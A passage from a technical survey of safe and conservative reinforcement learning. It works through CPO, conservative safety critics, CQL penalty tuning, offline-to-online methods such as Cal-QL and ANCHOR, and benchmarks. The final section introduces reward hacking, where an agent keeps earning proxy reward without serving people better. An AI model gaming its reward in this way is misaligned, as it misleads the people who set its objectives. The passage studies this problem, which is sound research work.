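With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon_C = 0.1$, the permitted excess is about 140. If each unsafe step costs 1, no policy can have an expected discounted cost above 100, so the bound allows more cost than the worst policy could incur. With $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon_C$ unchanged, $\delta$ would have to fall to about 0.0000005 to bring the excess below 1.

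Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that adds the distance penalty to the predicted cost before comparing it with the limit. If the first policy meets the limit and all estimates are exact, every later policy meets it too. They do not use this update because the penalty is steep when $\gamma$ is close to 1, which might make the steps very small.

In practice, CPO also replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations estimated from samples. Errors in these approximations can push a policy over the cost limit. If no policy within the trust region then satisfies the approximate constraint, CPO takes a recovery step aimed only at reducing cost. It can also add to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. This deliberately overstates the cost to leave a margin for errors in the approximations.

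In the experiments, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle or collecting apples, and incurred costs for leaving a safe zone or touching bombs. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and largely kept it there. The main alternative was a primal-dual method, which multiplies the cost by a penalty that rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. Its cost often overshot or undershot the limit. With a four-legged robot, the method roughly met the limit until the robot learned to run, at around the 350th update. The cost then rose faster than the penalty.

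Fixed penalties were even harder to set. In the same task, a penalty of 1 led to massive costs, while with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. CPO was clearly easier to use than either alternative, although most of its learning curves show the overstated cost that the algorithm limits rather than the true cost. Measured by true cost, CPO nearly met the limit without the extra margin, and adding the margin removed almost all of the remaining excess.

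### A critic that overestimates danger

Conservative safety critics (CSC), the method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, uses a pessimistic estimate of danger. The environment only has to signal whether a catastrophic failure has occurred, such as a robot falling over, and a failure ends the episode. The designers set a limit $\chi$ on the probability of failure in an episode. The safety critic $Q_C(s,a)$ estimates the probability of failure after action $a$ in state $s$.

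To train the critic, Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the penalty in conservative Q-learning (CQL). The critic minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[Q_C(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}\left[Q_C(s,a)\right]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\big(Q_C(s,a)-y_C(s,a)\big)^2\right]$$

where $\mathcal D$ holds the agent's experience so far and $y_C$ is the training target, built from recorded failures and the critic's estimate for the next state. The objective now *raises* estimates for actions the current policy favours and lowers them for actions in the data. In a table, the solution is

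$$\hat Q_C(s,a) = y_C(s,a) + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the mixture of policies that produced the data. Suppose the robot's log contains one collision in 95 aisle trips and none in 5 shortcut trips, and the new policy takes each route half the time. With $\alpha = 0.02$ and no later steps, the estimates are as follows.

| | True risk | Recorded rate | $\pi/\pi_\beta$ | Critic's estimate |
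|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle | 1% | 1.1% | 0.53 | 0.1% |
| Shortcut | 10% | 0% | 10 | 18% |
| Policy that picks each half the time | 5.5% | 0.5% | | 9.1% |

The critic correctly ranks the shortcut as more dangerous and overestimates the risk of the policy as a whole, but it *underestimates* the risk of the aisle by a factor of ten. CQL has the same limitation, but it matters more here because CSC also uses the critic to judge single actions.

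Before the agent acts, it samples an action from its policy and accepts it only if the estimated risk is at most

$$\tau = (1-\gamma)\left(\chi - \hat V_C\right)$$

where $\hat V_C$ is the failure rate in the previous round of episodes. If the action is too risky, the agent samples another. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\chi = 0.03$, the threshold is 0.0003 after a round without failures. It falls to zero if 3 per cent of the episodes failed, and below zero if more did. No probability can be negative, so after a bad round no action can pass.

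An agent that waited for a safe enough action might wait forever, because every available action may be too risky. In practice, it samples up to 100 times and picks the acceptable action with the lowest estimated risk. If none is acceptable, it takes the least risky of the rejected ones. For example, a robot skidding towards a shelf may find that every option has an estimated risk above 20 per cent, and it will still take the one with the lowest estimate. Taken literally, this rule selects the lowest-risk sample in either case, so the threshold never changes which action the agent takes.

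The critic also affects learning. CSC solves almost the same update problem as CPO, with the critic's overestimated cost advantage $\hat A_C$ in place of the true one:

$$V_C(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_{\text{old}}},\,a\sim\pi}\left[\hat A_C(s,a)\right] \le \chi$$

Here $V_C(\pi)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ fails in an episode. The average KL divergence is again at most $\delta$. Bharadhwaj and colleagues enforce the risk constraint with an adjustable penalty, much like the primal-dual method that CPO outperformed. They measure $V_C(\pi_{\text{old}})$ from recent episodes.

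### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Theorem 1 in the CSC paper bounds the new policy's probability of failure. With high probability,

$$V_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; \chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The sampling error $\zeta$ comes from measuring the old policy's failure rate on a limited number of episodes. The last term is how CPO accounts for a change in state visits. The new term, $\Delta$, is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the new policy's cost advantage. If the constraint holds even with this overestimate, the true risk must be lower by $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$.

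With the paper's settings of $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is again about 140 if $\varepsilon_C = 0.1$. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the theorem gives designers no useful bound unless the overestimation cancels almost all of that term, which requires a $\Delta$ of about 1.4. Nobody can check whether $\Delta$ is that large, because measuring it requires the true failure probabilities.

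$\Delta$ cannot be that large in this example. The method caps the critic's estimates at 1, so the estimated advantage is at most 1, and the true average advantage is at least −0.1 in every state. $\Delta$ is therefore at most 1.1, and the bound on the probability of failure stays above 30.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues suggest choosing $\alpha$ large enough to outweigh the last term. They assume only that $\varepsilon_C$ is at most 2, in which case $\Delta$ has to exceed 28. Their formula for the necessary $\alpha$ divides by a measure of how much an update changes the policy. For small updates, that measure is about twice the KL divergence, or at most about 0.02 with their settings. If we ignore sampling error, $\alpha$ would have to be at least 1,400, but they used 0.5.

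The formula also shows that the method's two conservative parts, the penalty and the small policy updates, work against each other. As in CQL, the penalty has an effect only to the extent that the policy differs from the data. Small updates keep the policy close to recent data, so they reduce the overestimation that the theorem relies on. Older experience in $\mathcal D$ restores some of that overestimation, but the theorem doesn't quantify how much.

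The proof and the algorithm differ in two more ways. The proof assumes that every action the agent takes has passed the threshold, which is false whenever the agent takes the least risky of the rejected actions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee early in training. The bound also comes from a result about *discounted* cost, but they interpret $V_C$ as the undiscounted probability of failure. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure at step 300 of an episode counts about 5 per cent as much as one at the start.

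By another theorem in the paper, the total number of failures grows no faster than the square root of the number of samples, provided the limit $\chi$ shrinks at a suitable rate. Four times as much training would then at most double the bound on failures. But the proof drops the last term of Theorem 1 on the assumption that the overestimation outweighs it, so this result has the same weakness.

### Failures in the experiments

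Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated tasks with four random seeds each. In two tasks, a point-shaped agent or a car had to cross a maze with traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or without pushing it out of bounds. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. They compared CSC with CPO, TRPO, TRPO plus a penalty of 10 for each failure, and a safety critic that measures uncertainty through an ensemble of 20 networks.

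"Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration" reports up to 50 per cent fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better rewards. CPO and the ensemble also came close to zero failures eventually, but CSC reached that point much earlier in training, which matters if each failure breaks a robot.

It is less clear that the reversed penalty was responsible. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried $\alpha$ at 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found almost the same performance. If exaggerating the risk prevented the failures, changing the strength of the exaggeration a hundredfold should have had some effect. Choosing the least risky of up to 100 sampled actions may account for much of the improvement, since this only requires ranking the risks well.

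Failures continued even when the designers set $\chi$ to zero, because the agent has to fail a few times to learn what is dangerous and because an untrained critic makes large errors. Failure rates fell below the chosen threshold after about 500 episodes. If a tenth of those episodes ended in failure, there would be 50 accidents. In the car task, starting with 1,000 recorded steps labelled safe or unsafe reduced failures substantially. The walking robot started from a controller that could already stand.

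### Learning safely from a fixed dataset

Offline learning eliminates accidents during training, but also the feedback that corrects the critic. The agent therefore needs to be pessimistic about both reward and cost.

Constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ), which Xu, Zhan and Zhu introduced in 2021, trains a separate estimate for each. It pushes up the estimated cost of actions that look unlike those in the dataset, much as CSC does. It then uses the cost estimate to correct the reward estimate. When it calculates the value of the next state, it counts the value of any next action as zero if that action's estimated cost exceeds the limit:

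$$Q_R(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[\mathbb{1}\{Q_C(s',a')\le \kappa\}\;Q_R(s',a')\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shortcut leads to a corner where the only fast route onwards has a high estimated cost. The reward from that route then no longer counts in favour of the shortcut, so the robot learns to avoid the corner. Setting the value to zero discourages danger only if rewards are positive. If every step had a negative reward, a value of zero would make the dangerous route look attractive.

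Xu and colleagues argue that simply adding a cost limit to an existing offline method gives suboptimal policies. To compare such methods on equal terms, Liu, Guo and colleagues released *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* in 2023, with datasets for 38 tasks ranging from robot control to driving. They test each finished policy by running it in a simulator and checking its cost against a limit. In the real settings that motivate offline learning, nobody can run this check before deployment, so the cost estimate must already be accurate when the policy is deployed.

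A log of driving data collected only from careful drivers may contain no collisions, in which case an agent cannot learn from it which actions cause them. Its only safeguard is then to assume that unfamiliar actions are dangerous.

### Violations that final scores hide

A policy that ends training within its cost limit may have exceeded that limit for much of the run. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CRAX*, a benchmark of eight simulated tasks at three difficulty levels. They trained each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds, and counted the final policy as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. The table gives the results over all 24 combinations of task and level.

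| Method | Treatment of cost | Safe at the end | Highest reward among safe methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Learns a penalty weight | 23 | 2 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the weight with a feedback controller | 19 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining cost budget | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the limit is exceeded | 17 | 8 |
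| FOCOPS | Limits cost within a trust region | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 3 |

PPOLag was almost always safe at the end but rarely earned high rewards. P3O had the most wins and was safe in 17 cases. The benchmark does not include CPO or safety critics, although Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) note in *SB-TRPO* that FOCOPS solves almost the same update problem as CPO. PPO ignores cost but still finished within the limit on two of the easiest-level tasks, so staying within the limit on those tasks is not evidence that a safety method works.

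For four of the methods, Tomilin and colleagues also measured the average excess over the limit during training on the easiest level. P3O learned fastest on average, but it had the largest excess on all but one task. On a task in which a humanoid robot had to walk below a speed limit, its excess averaged more than the entire budget of 25 per episode. PPOLag and PPOPID also exceeded the limit on this task, but all three methods met it by the end of training, so a table of final scores would not show these violations.

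On two navigation tasks, all four methods had noticeable violations, because the agent first had to discover which behaviour was unsafe. For the humanoid, 500 million steps correspond to about 87 days of continuous walking. Violations during training harm nobody in a simulator, but the final score is not enough to judge a method that a robot must use while it works in a warehouse.

The benchmark also shows how uncertain results from a few seeds can be. On the easiest level, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a final score was about plus or minus 40 per cent of the average with three seeds, and 22 per cent with five. Sometimes three runs agreed by chance, which made the interval misleadingly narrow. The CSC experiments used different tasks, but they had only four seeds, so the reported reduction of up to 50 per cent could be considerably off. Tuning can also change how algorithms rank.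 On one task, reducing PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81, above the reward of FOCOPS.

Learning from camera images reduced reward and made the cost limit harder to meet. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a useful policy from images, even without a cost limit. On the other three, the constrained methods earned less reward than the unconstrained ones and still did not reliably stay within the limit.

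### A limit on the average, an episode or a step

All the results in CRAX concern *average* cost, so a policy that causes rare but severe harm can still count as safe. CPO's constraint has the same form, with discounting. *TRC* (2023), a trust-region method based on conditional value at risk, writes CPO's limit as $d/(1-\gamma)$, where $d$ can be read as the average cost allowed per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, allowing 0.05 per step gives a limit of 5, but the agent may incur that cost unevenly within or between episodes.

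A limit on episodes instead restricts how often the total cost of a run may exceed some level. The average cost alone is a fairly poor guide to how often that happens. If costs have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that at most 20 per cent of episodes cost 25 or more. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, a 2026 extension of CPO, is named after that inequality.

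The strictest limit applies to every step and allows no violation at all:

$$\Pr\big(c_t > 0 \text{ for some step } t\big) = 0$$

Even coming close to zero violations is hard, because small risks add up over an episode. If each step carries the same independent risk of a violation, that risk must be no more than about 0.002 per cent for 99 per cent of 500-step episodes to be free of violations.

Since costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that violations have zero probability. In principle, designers could therefore run CPO with $\kappa = 0$. Wagner and colleagues show how this can go wrong. In a warehouse version of their example, the robot chooses whether to enter the loading bay. Once inside, it can drive slowly and deliver a parcel, or drive fast and risk a collision. The best safe policy always enters and drives slowly.

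Suppose the robot starts by entering the bay 10 per cent of the time and sometimes drives fast inside. No policy within the trust region has zero cost, so CPO takes recovery steps that reduce cost as quickly as possible. As long as the robot might drive fast in the bay, entering more often would increase the risk, so CPO never raises the probability of entering. The robot eventually becomes safe but earns at most a tenth of the best possible reward.

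At each step, Wagner and colleagues' method, SB-TRPO, computes the largest reduction in cost available within the trust region, requires only a fraction $\beta$ of it, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. If the largest available reduction would bring the expected cost from 8 to 4, then with $\beta = 0.75$ the update must bring it to 5 or lower. Setting $\beta = 1$ recovers CPO. Wagner and colleagues prove that, for a finite problem with exact updates, any $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1 leads to the lowest achievable cost and, among policies with that cost, the highest reward.

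They compared a practical version, which uses approximate gradients, with ten other methods on seven tasks with five seeds. All the other methods had a cost limit of zero. The table shows the share of episodes without any violation, and the average reward, counting episodes with a violation as zero.

| Task | Violation-free, SB-TRPO | Violation-free, CPO | Safe reward, SB-TRPO | Safe reward, CPO |
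|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 99% | 99% | 7.5 | 0.96 |
| Point, push | 79% | 77% | 0.33 | −1.2 |
| Car, push | 71% | 93% | 0.38 | −1.3 |
| Point, goal | 68% | 86% | 1.6 | −1.3 |
| Car, goal | 66% | 82% | 1.4 | −0.73 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 100% | 100% | 860 | 880 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 98% | 99% | 48 | −3.8 |

CPO was much safer on three of the tasks, but its safe reward was negative on five of the seven. Its updates often pointed away from higher reward or were neutral towards it, which suggests that it spent much of its training in recovery. SB-TRPO kept learning the task, but it violated the constraints in about a third of the episodes on the two goal tasks. Neither method came close to eliminating violations on the harder tasks, although the target for both was zero.

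The goal tasks also show how much the choice of limit matters. SB-TRPO's average cost there was about 18, which would meet the customary limit of 25, even though roughly one episode in three contained a violation. Those episodes must have averaged a cost of more than 50.

Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place where violations do no harm, so their results cover the finished policy, not violations during training. They also raised the other methods' cost limit from 0 to 15. On the easier tasks, this made the methods less safe with little gain in reward. On the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly while safety clearly fell. They recommend adding separate safeguards when deploying SB-TRPO.

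## When the penalty is too strong, too weak or misplaced

Most conservative methods have a setting that determines how cautious they are, such as the penalty weight $\alpha$ in conservative Q-learning (CQL). A badly chosen weight can ruin a policy even if the reward function measures exactly what the designers want. If the weight is too low, the agent still overestimates the value of some actions, and if it is too high, the agent passes over good actions that the data support, which is called over-conservatism. The penalty can also be reasonable on average but fall on the wrong actions.

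### What the weight does to the estimates

In the earlier warehouse log, the five shortcut trips averaged 1.3, against 1.0 for the aisle, although the shortcut's true value is 0.7. Under the common, softer version of CQL, the shortcut keeps the higher estimate unless $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.032. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the estimates settle at about 1.01 for the aisle and 1.20 for the shortcut, so the robot still prefers the shortcut and overrates it by 0.5.

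A high weight flattens differences that the policy needs. Suppose the log instead covers two aisles, each with half of the trips, and their average rewards are 1.0 and 1.1. Both have plenty of data, so there is little reason for pessimism about either. For two equally common actions whose recorded averages differ by a small amount $d$, setting the derivative of the CQL objective to zero gives an estimated difference of about

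$$\frac{d}{1+\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the gap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.05, and with $\alpha = 10$ it shrinks to 0.009. The order is still correct, but at $\alpha = 10$ a network with a fitting error of 0.01 can reverse it. As $\alpha$ grows, the estimates depend less on the rewards and more on how often the behaviour policy took each action.

A strong penalty also lowers the estimates overall in long tasks, where penalties add up from state to state. If a policy departs slightly from the behaviour policy in every state, with $D(s) = 0.1$ in the notation of CQL's theorems, a weight of 5 subtracts 0.5 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that adds up to 50, half the highest possible value if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

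The penalty is misplaced when it falls on good actions that are rare in the data. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, observe that actions with only a few records look uncertain, as missing actions do, although those few records may be the most valuable in the dataset. To test CQL on such data, they mixed recordings of a random policy and an expert for two simulated robots. Each dataset had a million samples, of which 50 to 90 per cent came from the random policy. CQL performed worse as the random share rose. But the number of expert samples also fell, from 500,000 to 100,000, which would have left any method with less to learn from, so pessimism may not be the cause.

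### Why nobody can calculate the right weight

CQL's lower bound holds if the weight is large enough, and the theory gives a formula for "large enough". In the version that Zhang and colleagues prove, every recorded state must satisfy

$$\alpha > \frac{C R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n(s)}}\cdot\frac{1}{D(s)-\delta(s)}$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of records in the state, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\delta(s)$ is a tolerance that they add. Setting $\delta(s)$ to zero gives the condition for ordinary CQL. The constant $C$ depends on the true rewards and transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know.

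Even with generous guesses for these values, the required weight is impractically large. With $C = 1$, $R_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $D(s) = 0.1$, the weight must exceed 100 if each state has 100 records. If exact states almost never repeat, $n(s)$ is about 1 and the weight must exceed 1,000. For comparison, *ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) trained CQL with a weight of 5 on simulated kitchen tasks.

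Simply choosing a huge weight does not help, because another bound gets worse as the weight grows. Kim and Oh bound how far the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the optimal policy $\pi^*$. For ordinary CQL, and leaving out sampling error, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi^*}}\left[d_{\mathrm{TV}}(s)\left(\sum_a\frac{\pi^*(a|s)+\hat\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}D(s)\right)\right]$$

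where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(s)$ is the total variation distance between the two policies in state $s$. Suppose that in every state the optimal action makes up 5 per cent of the data, and the learned policy always takes the other action. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is then about $5{,}250\,\alpha$. No shortfall can exceed 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound says nothing once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.02. One theorem asks for a weight in the hundreds and the other becomes empty far below 1, so together they give practitioners no usable value.

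Researchers therefore try several weights and keep the one whose policy performs best. Kim and Oh cite three earlier studies that found CQL extremely sensitive to the weight $\alpha$.

The lower bound holds if the tuned penalty weight exceeds the theoretical threshold, but a good score does not show that it does. Outside a simulator, each tuning trial also means running a policy that may be bad.

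Designers can still get a different guarantee by choosing the weight on one part of the log and testing the resulting policy once on the rest, as in high confidence policy improvement. They must not test every candidate. Cho and colleagues, for example, chose among 18 combinations of settings for each environment. If all 18 policies were below the floor and each test had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving one, the chance of approving at least one could be as high as 90 per cent.

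### Closest to the data is not always best

Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that picking the weight that keeps the policy closest to the data can select the wrong value. This method is meant to tune the weight without running the policy.

In one experiment, researchers trained CQL with different penalty weights on Cube Double, a simulated task in which a robot arm moves two cubes. The weight could affect the policy only through the value estimates, because the policy's own objective stayed the same. To measure how close the policy stayed to the data, they also trained an imitator on that data. At each of 32 recorded situations, they drew 1,000 actions from the imitator and 1,000 from the CQL policy. They projected the actions onto a plane, marked a region that should contain 95 per cent of the imitator's actions, and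 counted how many of CQL's fell outside it.

The share outside the data was lowest at $\alpha = 2$, but the success rate peaked at $\alpha = 10$. Above 10, success declined and the policy no longer moved steadily closer to the data. The difference between the two optima is not surprising, because an imitator in the same study succeeded only about 6 per cent of the time on this task, and a policy that does much better has to choose different actions from the imitator's.

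Lin and colleagues suggest that a very strong penalty compresses the range of values until the critic gives different actions nearly the same value. This fits the flattening in the two-aisle example, but they did not measure the range of values in this experiment. The simple calculation also predicts that a soft policy would match the data more closely as $\alpha$ rises, which did not happen, so something about the network must also matter. The evidence comes from one environment, and the projection onto a plane can hide differences between actions.

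Their alternative removes the penalty's influence on the policy. An imitation policy generates $N$ actions, and the critic only selects the one with the highest estimated value. With the critic from IQL, a method that learns values only from recorded actions, the average success rate over 30 tasks rose from 47.9 to 68.5 per cent. Even a plain Q-learning critic without pessimism averaged about 62 per cent, so restricting the choice to imitated actions provided much of the benefit of a penalty.

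Designers still have to calibrate the agent's caution, now by choosing $N$. On Cube Double, the IQL critic succeeded 5 per cent of the time with one proposal, 77 per cent with four and 62 per cent with 32. Lin and colleagues attribute such declines to the critic, because a larger set of proposals is more likely to include an unusual action that it overrates. Designers can change $N$ without retraining, so tuning takes less computation. For the IQL critic, however, Lin and colleagues chose $N$ separately for each task using the same results they report, so the average of 68.5 is probably somewhat too high. The method improves performance but offers no formal guarantee.

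### When a pessimistic policy goes online

Designers often want a pretrained agent to keep learning once it can act. Low estimates can then mislead the agent, because it compares them with real rewards. Suppose the pretrained policy would earn 50 points from some state, but the critic estimates only 20. If the agent tries a worse action that earns 30, that action looks like an improvement, and the agent may abandon a good policy for it.

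Cal-QL, which Nakamoto and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early attempt to prevent this. It changes the part of the CQL penalty that pushes values down, replacing

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] \quad\text{with}\quad \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\big)\right]$$

Here $V^{\mu}(s)$ is the value of a reference policy, which designers can estimate from recorded rewards. Once an action's estimate falls below this value, the penalty stops pushing it down. If the reference policy is worth 45 in the example, the penalty no longer drives the estimate to 20, and the learned policy is less likely to choose an action that earns 30. The change is meant to restore performance, and it is compatible with a lower bound only where the learned policy is at least as good as the reference policy. Otherwise, the penalty stops at a value that is already too high.

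Cho and colleagues tested the effect of the penalty separately from the effect of losing the offline data. They continued to train CQL policies online on four robot tasks, with five random seeds. When the agent did not have the offline data, removing the penalty gave similar or better final success on all four tasks. When the agent kept the penalty, removing the offline data often caused an early collapse. The exception was a door-opening task in which the pretrained policy rarely succeeded anyway. These comparisons do not include an agent with the offline data but no penalty, so they do not show whether the two effects are independent.

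On one kitchen task, CQL's success rate fell from 70 per cent to zero within 100,000 online steps, and had recovered only to 44 per cent after 400,000. The table gives averages over six tasks, all without offline data. The drop is the initial success rate minus the lowest rate in the first 100,000 steps, in percentage points.

| Method | What it does online | Success at start | Early drop | Success at end |
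|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | Keeps the full penalty | 41.3% | 38.5 | 61.7% |
| Cal-QL | Keeps a calibrated penalty | 44.3% | 34.5 | 69.2% |
| WSRL | Collects data with the old policy, then drops the penalty | 45.0% | 36.7 | 84.2% |
| PORL | Keeps the old policy but trains a new critic | 48.8% | 47.3 | 79.2% |
| ANCHOR | Temporarily keeps the policy near the old one | 45.7% | 11.7 | 95.7% |

Cal-QL did only slightly better than CQL. Adjusting its penalty weight reduced the collapse in two maze tasks but not consistently elsewhere. Cho and colleagues also slowed changes in the critic directly, but the policy still collapsed.

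ANCHOR, their own method, acts on the policy. At online step $t$, it maximises the estimated value minus $\beta_t$ times the KL divergence from the pretrained policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$. In a single state, the ideal solution is

$$\pi_t(a|s) \propto \pi_{\text{off}}(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_t(s,a)}{\beta_t}\right)$$

If the pretrained robot takes the shortcut 5 per cent of the time and the critic wrongly rates the shortcut 0.3 above the aisle, the new policy takes it 6.6 per cent of the time with $\beta_t = 1$ and 51 per cent of the time with $\beta_t = 0.1$. ANCHOR starts with a larger $\beta_t$ and reduces it steadily to zero, so a mistaken critic has little influence at first and the policy can later improve beyond the old one.

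A separate test on a kitchen task isolated the effect of this anchor. Two agents reduced the CQL penalty on the same schedule, but only one had the anchor. The early drop was 3 percentage points with the anchor and 57 without it.

ANCHOR can also keep a small CQL penalty, but the best setting was zero in four of the six tasks. In the two kitchen tasks it was 1, down from 5 during offline training. When Cho and colleagues kept the full penalty, final success was lowest on two of three tasks. Removing it made the early drop larger on one kitchen task. A small penalty helped in some cases, but the anchor accounts for most of the stability.

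ANCHOR may only have delayed part of the collapse. On the same kitchen task, its largest drop was 3 points in the first 100,000 steps but 22 points over the whole run, and the anchor did not reach zero until step 160,000. ANCHOR also failed to improve on its pretrained policy in a larger maze, where only Cal-QL made meaningful progress.

The theory behind ANCHOR explains why an anchor could help, but it does not guarantee good performance. It assumes that the critic is accurate in the states the old policy visits, and that small changes to the policy cause only small changes in how often it visits each state. It also assumes a firm limit on the KL divergence, which the adjustable penalty does not enforce.

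Kim and Oh's multi-step version of CQL, called CPQL, is meant to avoid excessive pessimism before online training begins. In their experiments, CQL's performance fell more sharply online when the penalty had been weighted more heavily offline. Agents pretrained with CPQL avoided the drop or recovered quickly. Kim and Oh also prove that a mixture of the learned policy and the behaviour policy performs at least as well as the behaviour policy if the penalty outweighs sampling error. CPQL comes closest to restoring both performance and a guarantee, but the penalty weight needed for the guarantee is still unknown, and the guarantee, like their lower bound, covers only the mixture.

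### Adapting the penalty to the data

A single weight cannot suit both a busy aisle and a loading bay that the robot has rarely visited. Zhang and colleagues were among those who tried to vary the penalty from state to state. They subtract a tolerance from its effect:

$$\delta(s) = \min\big(D(s),\,\Delta\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest departure from the data that they are willing to excuse. In the original example, the fifty-fifty policy has a true value of 0.85, and CQL with $\alpha = 0.1$ estimates it at 0.72. With $\Delta = 1$, the estimate rises to 0.82, which is a tighter lower bound. With $\Delta = 2$, it rises to 0.92 and is no longer a lower bound at all.

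The tolerance uses up the margin that protected the estimate from sampling error. If $D(s)$ is below $\Delta$ in any state, Zhang and colleagues' condition for $\alpha$ divides by zero, so no finite weight satisfies it. The method gives up the guarantee for better performance. They report better results than earlier methods on most tasks, but their full method also trains more often on rare data, so the tighter bound may not account for all of the improvement.

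Zhou, Luo and Huang (2026), in *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation*, instead vary the weight according to how unfamiliar an action looks. In its simplest form, the weight is

$$\alpha(s,a) = \big(1-M(s,a)\big)\,\alpha_0$$

where a separate network gives the score $M$, which is close to 1 for actions like those in the data and falls towards 0 for unfamiliar ones. With $\alpha_0 = 5$, an action that scores 0.95 gets a weight of 0.25, and one that scores 0.2 gets a weight of 4. In practice most scores were high, which made the penalty too weak almost everywhere. Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced the straight line with a curve that has its own adjustable parameter, so designers must now choose two numbers instead of one.

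This approach targets performance and adds no formal guarantee. An action can look familiar and still have a wrong value. If the network treats the shortcut as familiar because of its five lucky trips, it may reduce the penalty where the robot needs it. Zhou and colleagues' method also uses an oracle to compare the policy's actions with recorded ones. In their experiments, the oracle was the value function of a stronger policy, trained with an algorithm that continues learning online, so their agent had information that ordinary offline methods lack.

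Conformal prediction seems to promise a firmer basis, because it turns past errors into a limit for new ones without assuming how the errors are distributed. Upadhyay uses it in UNIQ, which sets aside a fifth of the data and calculates, for each transition in it,

$$\left|\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\right|$$

UNIQ measures how well the estimated values of two successive states fit the recorded reward. If designers choose a 95 per cent level, it sets a limit $\hat q$ so that the mismatch for a new transition from the same data has at least a 95 per cent probability of staying within that limit. UNIQ then divides the ensemble's disagreement about a state by $\hat q$ and becomes more pessimistic as the result rises.

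The guarantee is valid, but it concerns how well successive estimates fit together, and a bad value function can fit well. If every estimate is 10 points too high and $\gamma = 0.99$, the error changes the fit by only 0.1. The 95 per cent coverage also applies to the data as a whole, so the limit could fail on every transition in a loading bay that makes up 1 per cent of the log. The guarantee also doesn't cover the different states that the learned policy may visit. Upadhyay acknowledges that $\hat q$ is a common scale, not a guarantee for each state, and that the coverage holds only at calibration, because the networks keep changing afterwards.

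The common scale seemed to improve performance. In a test on four tasks with one random seed, removing it lowered the average score from 59.4 to 45.2. But UNIQ also subtracts $\kappa$ times the ensemble's disagreement from its value targets, and $\kappa$ still needs tuning for each task. With $\kappa = 1$, UNIQ scored 77.4 on a walking task and 13.7 on a hopping task. Tuning $\kappa$ for each task gave the average of 59.4, while setting it to zero everywhere gave 57.7. Another run with $\kappa = 0$ and apparently the same settings averaged 56.1. The 1.6-point difference between those two runs is almost as large as the 1.7-point gain from tuning.

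## When the reward being optimized is itself wrong

Even a perfectly tuned penalty protects only against errors in estimating the reward the agent receives. That reward is usually a proxy for what people want, and the two can differ however accurately the agent estimates the proxy. Researchers call it reward hacking, or overoptimization, when an agent keeps earning more proxy reward without serving people better.

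The case for pessimism as a protection against a wrong reward runs as follows.

1. The agent chooses the option with the highest lower bound on its average proxy reward.
2. The amount $\Gamma$ subtracted from each estimate covers the estimation error, so the option's true average proxy reward is at least the lower bound.
3. The same amount also covers any gap between the average proxy reward and the option's value to people.
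4. The option's value to people is therefore at least the lower bound.

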